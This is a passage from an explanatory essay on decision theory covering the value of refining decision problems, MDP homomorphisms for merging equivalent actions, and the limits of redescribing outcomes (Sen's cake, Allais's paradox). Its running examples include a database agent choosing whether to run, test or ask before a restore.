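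According to *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), Savage's ideal rules out such reversals because it treats every unstated consideration as already included. The paper instead accepts that more detail can change a choice, and recommends enlarging the small world over time. One objection is that an agent might commit to one act when further thought would have recommended another, and that doing both would guarantee a loss. The reply is that nobody would carry out the second act after committing to the first. This answers the objection about guaranteed losses, but an agent can still choose badly by stopping its deliberation too early.

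Causal theory has an additional difficulty. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports Joyce's argument that Lewis's version doesn't apply to the small-world decisions people face. The careless sailor example shows how it can go wrong. Lewis calculates an option's value within each column by the evidential formula, then weights the columns by their unconditional probabilities. Staying at home is worth 100 to the sailor. If her table has separate columns for a seaworthy and an unseaworthy boat, going to sea is worth 110, so she should go. If a single column covers both, the calculation reduces to the evidential formula and going is worth 74, so she should stay at home. A causal theorist therefore needs separate columns for any fact that matters and that the agent's choice is evidence about but doesn't affect. *Interventionist decision theory* proposes using causal models to adapt Lewis's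 theory to small worlds.

### Paying for more detail

Poh and Horvitz compare the expected benefit of refining a decision problem with its cost. Let μₖ be the value that option *k* would turn out to have after the refinement. The agent doesn't know these values yet, but she may have some idea of how they could turn out. The expected value of refinement is

$$EVR = E\big[\max_k \mu_k\big] - \max_k E[\mu_k].$$

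The first term is what she can expect if she refines before choosing, and the second is what she can expect if she chooses now. The difference is never negative, but refining is worthwhile only if that gain outweighs the time and effort it takes.

Suppose the host, before he thinks of drizzle, can spend an evening studying weather records. He expects to end up with a probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.5, and he considers every value in that range equally likely. He will move the party outdoors if the probability is below about 0.39. On average, studying the records raises the value of his choice from 0.61 to about 0.63, so the evening is worth about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is a sunny outdoor party.

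Assessing outcomes more carefully can gain little even when two options are nearly tied. After the host has divided rain into drizzle and downpour, the two locations are worth about 0.62 and 0.61. He could assess the new outcomes more carefully, but on the ranges that Poh and Horvitz give, neither location can be worth more than 0.63. The gain therefore can't exceed 0.01, and it averages less than 0.001.

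The value of a refinement also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the database agent could search its logs and learn whether the chance of a successful restore is 50% or 90%, which are equally likely. If it can only run the script or ask, it would ask at 50%, for an expected value of 20, and run the script at 90%, for an expected value of 60. The average is 40, which is 20 more than it gets by asking without searching. But if the agent can also test the backup, testing is best at any chance of success between 12.5% and about 97%, so the search can't change its choice and is worth nothing.

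To use this rule, an agent needs some idea of what the refinement might reveal. A walker who has never heard of tutsans sees no reason to ask which berries might be poisonous. In easy cases, working out the value of refinement may also take more effort than it saves.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use a related measure. For a simplified representation *c*, let π_c be the plan that looks best in it. The value of the representation is

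$$VOR(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c),$$

where *C(c)* is the mental cost of including its details and *U(π_c)* is how well the plan would do in the *actual* task. In their example, someone plans to pull a coffee table across a living room while ignoring the couch. The plan looks fine in the simplified room, but she stumbles over the couch when she carries it out. Similarly, "restore the database successfully" scores 100, but the act it recommends is worth -20. A list that includes testing recommends an act worth 66, so the extra detail is worth 86 before we subtract the cost of thinking about it.

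Ho and colleagues found signs that people simplify in roughly this way. In one experiment, 161 participants moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven blocks in the way, and then rated how aware they had been of each block. The measure predicted these ratings. In a later experiment, some blocks were far from the best route but important for finding it, and the measure also predicted how well participants remembered the blocks. It improved the predictions even after the researchers accounted for ten other explanations, including visual features of the maze.

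The experiments don't show how people find a good simplification, and Ho and colleagues leave this question open. Calculating *U(π_c)* exactly would require considering the full problem, which the person is trying to avoid. The mazes also displayed every block, so participants had to decide what to ignore but never had to think of a danger they couldn't see. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to driving. For example, a driver who overtakes while thinking only about the car in front may hit one in the passing lane.

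*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) shows that completely ignoring some states and concentrating on learning about the rest can be optimal in big worlds, but never in small ones, where the problem is simple relative to a person's cognitive ability. If the database agent has to ignore something, it should choose a possibility that would do little harm if it were wrong about it, such as a slightly slower restore.

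### Merging actions with the same effects

AI researchers have a more mechanical way to decide when two descriptions can share an entry. They represent the agent's problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. An *MDP homomorphism* maps this problem onto a smaller one. It maps each state *s* to a simpler state σ(*s*), and each action *a* available in *s* to a simpler action α_s(*a*). *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the condition for an exact merger: state-action pairs that share an entry must have the same reward and the same probability of leading to each simplified state. With bars for the smaller problem, the condition is

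$$r(s,a) = \bar r(\sigma(s), \alpha_s(a)), \qquad \sum_{s':\,\sigma(s')=t} P(s' \mid s,a) = \bar P(t \mid \sigma(s), \alpha_s(a))$$

for every simplified state *t*.

The agent can merge typing the restore command with clicking a button that sends it, because the two satisfy this condition. Restoring over the live database and restoring to a spare machine fail it, because a failure does much more harm in the first case.

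*Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) traces the idea to Ravindran and Barto (2001) and explains that merging preserves the best achievable value. Ravindran and Barto turn a policy for the smaller problem into one for the original by dividing the probability of each merged action equally among the actions it stands for. Merging also solves the problem of the walker with ninety descriptions of eating a berry. If she merges them before applying softmax, she eats about 1% of the time, however many descriptions she has.

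Actions can also be equivalent across different states. *Using Forwards-Backwards Models to Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2022) merges state-action pairs that lead to the same result. In a grid, stepping right into a square and stepping up into it both leave the agent in that square, so it can learn one value for both. The agent then needs to learn values for only one action per state, instead of every state-action pair. The method is exact only if its assumptions hold and its models perfectly predict both the state an action leads to and the state it was taken from. If stepping up used more fuel, the rewards would differ and it would be wrong to merge the two pairs.

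Exact matches are rare outside simple problems. As *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, Ravindran and Barto later extended their framework to pairs that are only similar. The agent then has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule based on an upper limit on how far the agent's values can be from the correct ones:

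$$\text{value error} \le \frac{\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the original. As before, γ is the weight on later rewards. More practice helps while the learning error is the larger of the two. Once it has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, the agent gains little from further practice on the simplified problem and should add detail.

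In a taxi problem with 3,006 state-action pairs, exact merging kept 33% of the pairs. Rosas's method first found an optimal policy at an effective size of 16%, mostly by simplifying actions, because picking up and dropping off passengers matters only in certain places. In a four-room maze, the figures were 95% and 32%, respectively. These reductions are possible because an agent can choose the best action without knowing the exact value of every alternative. But Rosas tested the method only on small problems with complete lists of states and actions. In practice, the method also uses the average distortion instead of the worst case specified in the formula, so it could miss a rare but disastrous difference.

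Merging actions can even reintroduce a description that presupposes a fact. In Rosas's example of walking, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. This description works well for a walker who can feel which leg is planted. In the example of the two berries, one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan. "Eat the blueberry" means reaching left in one state and right in the other, with the same result, so a homomorphism can merge the two into one action worth 10. An agent that can't tell the berries apart can't carry out this action, and reaching either way is worth -45. An agent should therefore merge actions across states only if it will know which state it is in.

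### Can redescription excuse any choice?

Anyone free to redescribe a decision can misuse that freedom. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered three pieces of cake takes the middle-sized one, but she takes the smallest when the largest isn't available. Her choices violate the basic consistency condition that removing an option she didn't choose shouldn't change her choice.

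Her defenders can say that she politely took the second-largest piece both times. Under this description, the two lists no longer contain the same things, so she hasn't violated the condition. But someone could defend any pattern of choices by redescribing the options. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned that without limits on redescription, decision theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

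As Baccelli and Mongin explain, the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit called *individuation by justifiers*. Under this principle, we should list two outcomes separately when the difference between them could rationally justify a preference, and otherwise treat them as the same. Suppose an agent runs the restore script on Tuesdays but not on Wednesdays, though the odds and stakes are the same on both days. We can't defend the agent's choices by listing "restored on a Tuesday" as a separate outcome unless there is a good reason to care about the day.

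James Dreier objected that a possible reason may not be the agent's own. The guest, for example, might have chosen without thinking about politeness. One alternative is to distinguish outcomes only when the agent prefers one to the other, but then we need evidence of her preferences beyond the choices we are trying to explain. Baccelli and Mongin think this alternative is better, though they doubt we could always get the evidence by asking her.

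The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous test case. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No assignment of utilities to the amounts of money fits both preferences, because both choices depend on whether 0.11 × *U*(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *U*(5 million) + 0.01 × *U*(nothing). A defender of expected utility theory can remove the conflict by adding regret to the outcome of getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million.

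Baccelli and Mongin reply that this redescription is incomplete. Someone who takes the certain million may regret missing five million, so the description of that outcome should include regret too, and the result then depends on which regret is stronger. They recommend developing a redescription into a full theory and checking whether it explains the choices. The redescription of Sen's example passes this test imperfectly, and that of Allais's example fails it. The redescription of a third example, about unknown probabilities, comes close to passing, partly because it also revises the states.

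Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, points out a technical problem with including feelings in outcomes. Savage's theorem requires that for every outcome there is an imaginary act that produces it in every state. If "a million, with anxiety about getting nothing" is an outcome, some act must produce it in every state. But the result of that act would be certain, so there would be nothing to be anxious about. Broome doesn't consider this problem serious, because the expected utility formula could be correct even if the requirement is false. Faria proposes keeping the outcomes simple in some cases and representing concerns such as hope in another part of the model.

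Standard decision theory can't settle which descriptions are legitimate. According to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), it assumes that the description already captures everything relevant to the agent. Deriving the description from the agent's choices doesn't settle the question either. Blume, Easley and Halpern do this in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), constructing the states and outcomes from a person's preferences among programs, but their method can also represent people who respond to differences in wording alone.

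Removing "successfully" from the database agent's list is easier to defend because the agent can't guarantee success, and someone can check that without knowing what the agent chose. We can ask for similar evidence in harder cases. Suppose the agent asks a person when its only options are asking and running the script, but runs the script when it can also test the backup. This violates the same condition as the guest's choices. But perhaps the company provides tests only for well-maintained backups, so seeing the test on the list raises the agent's estimate of success from 0.7 to 0.98. Running the script is then worth 92 and testing 88.4, so both choices are rational. This explanation changes a probability rather than an outcome, and someone could check whether it is true in the company's records.

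A sensible precaution is to fix the descriptions before calculating any scores, and to apply any later change to every option it affects. Otherwise, an agent could rationalize choosing a risky restore by adding "excitement" to its value only after it has scored lower than another option.

### Comparing the methods

The main methods require different information, and each has a case that it handles badly:

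| Method | What the agent needs to know | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the most specific descriptions | Which descriptions entail which | The walker keeps "eat a blueberry" and deletes "eat a berry" |
| Control constraint | Which facts are outside its control, and which of them it is certain of | Taken strictly, it rules out even "raise my hand" |
| Decisions as options | Which decisions it can make now | The marksman can't identify the exact posture he is choosing |
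| Pollock's measure | The chance of being able to try, the value of trying, and the value of doing nothing when it could have tried | An attacker both prevents the hiker from trying and harms her |
| Control labels | What each command is likely to do | A demon strikes before the agent can choose the label |
| Average over ways of acting | How likely it is to carry out the act in each way | The traveller could simply decide to take a taxi |
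| Best way of acting | That whoever fills in the details will know enough and share its aims | The driver must choose between tunnel and bridge without a traffic report |
| Worst way of acting | The worst outcome that fits each description | The traveller stays at home because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitchhiking |
| Expected value of refinement | How more detail might change the values, and what it would cost | The walker has never heard of tutsans |
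| Merging equivalent actions | The rewards and effects of each action, and the current state | The walker can't tell which of two berries is the blueberry |
| Individuation by justifiers | Which differences it is rational to care about | The guest had no thought of politeness |
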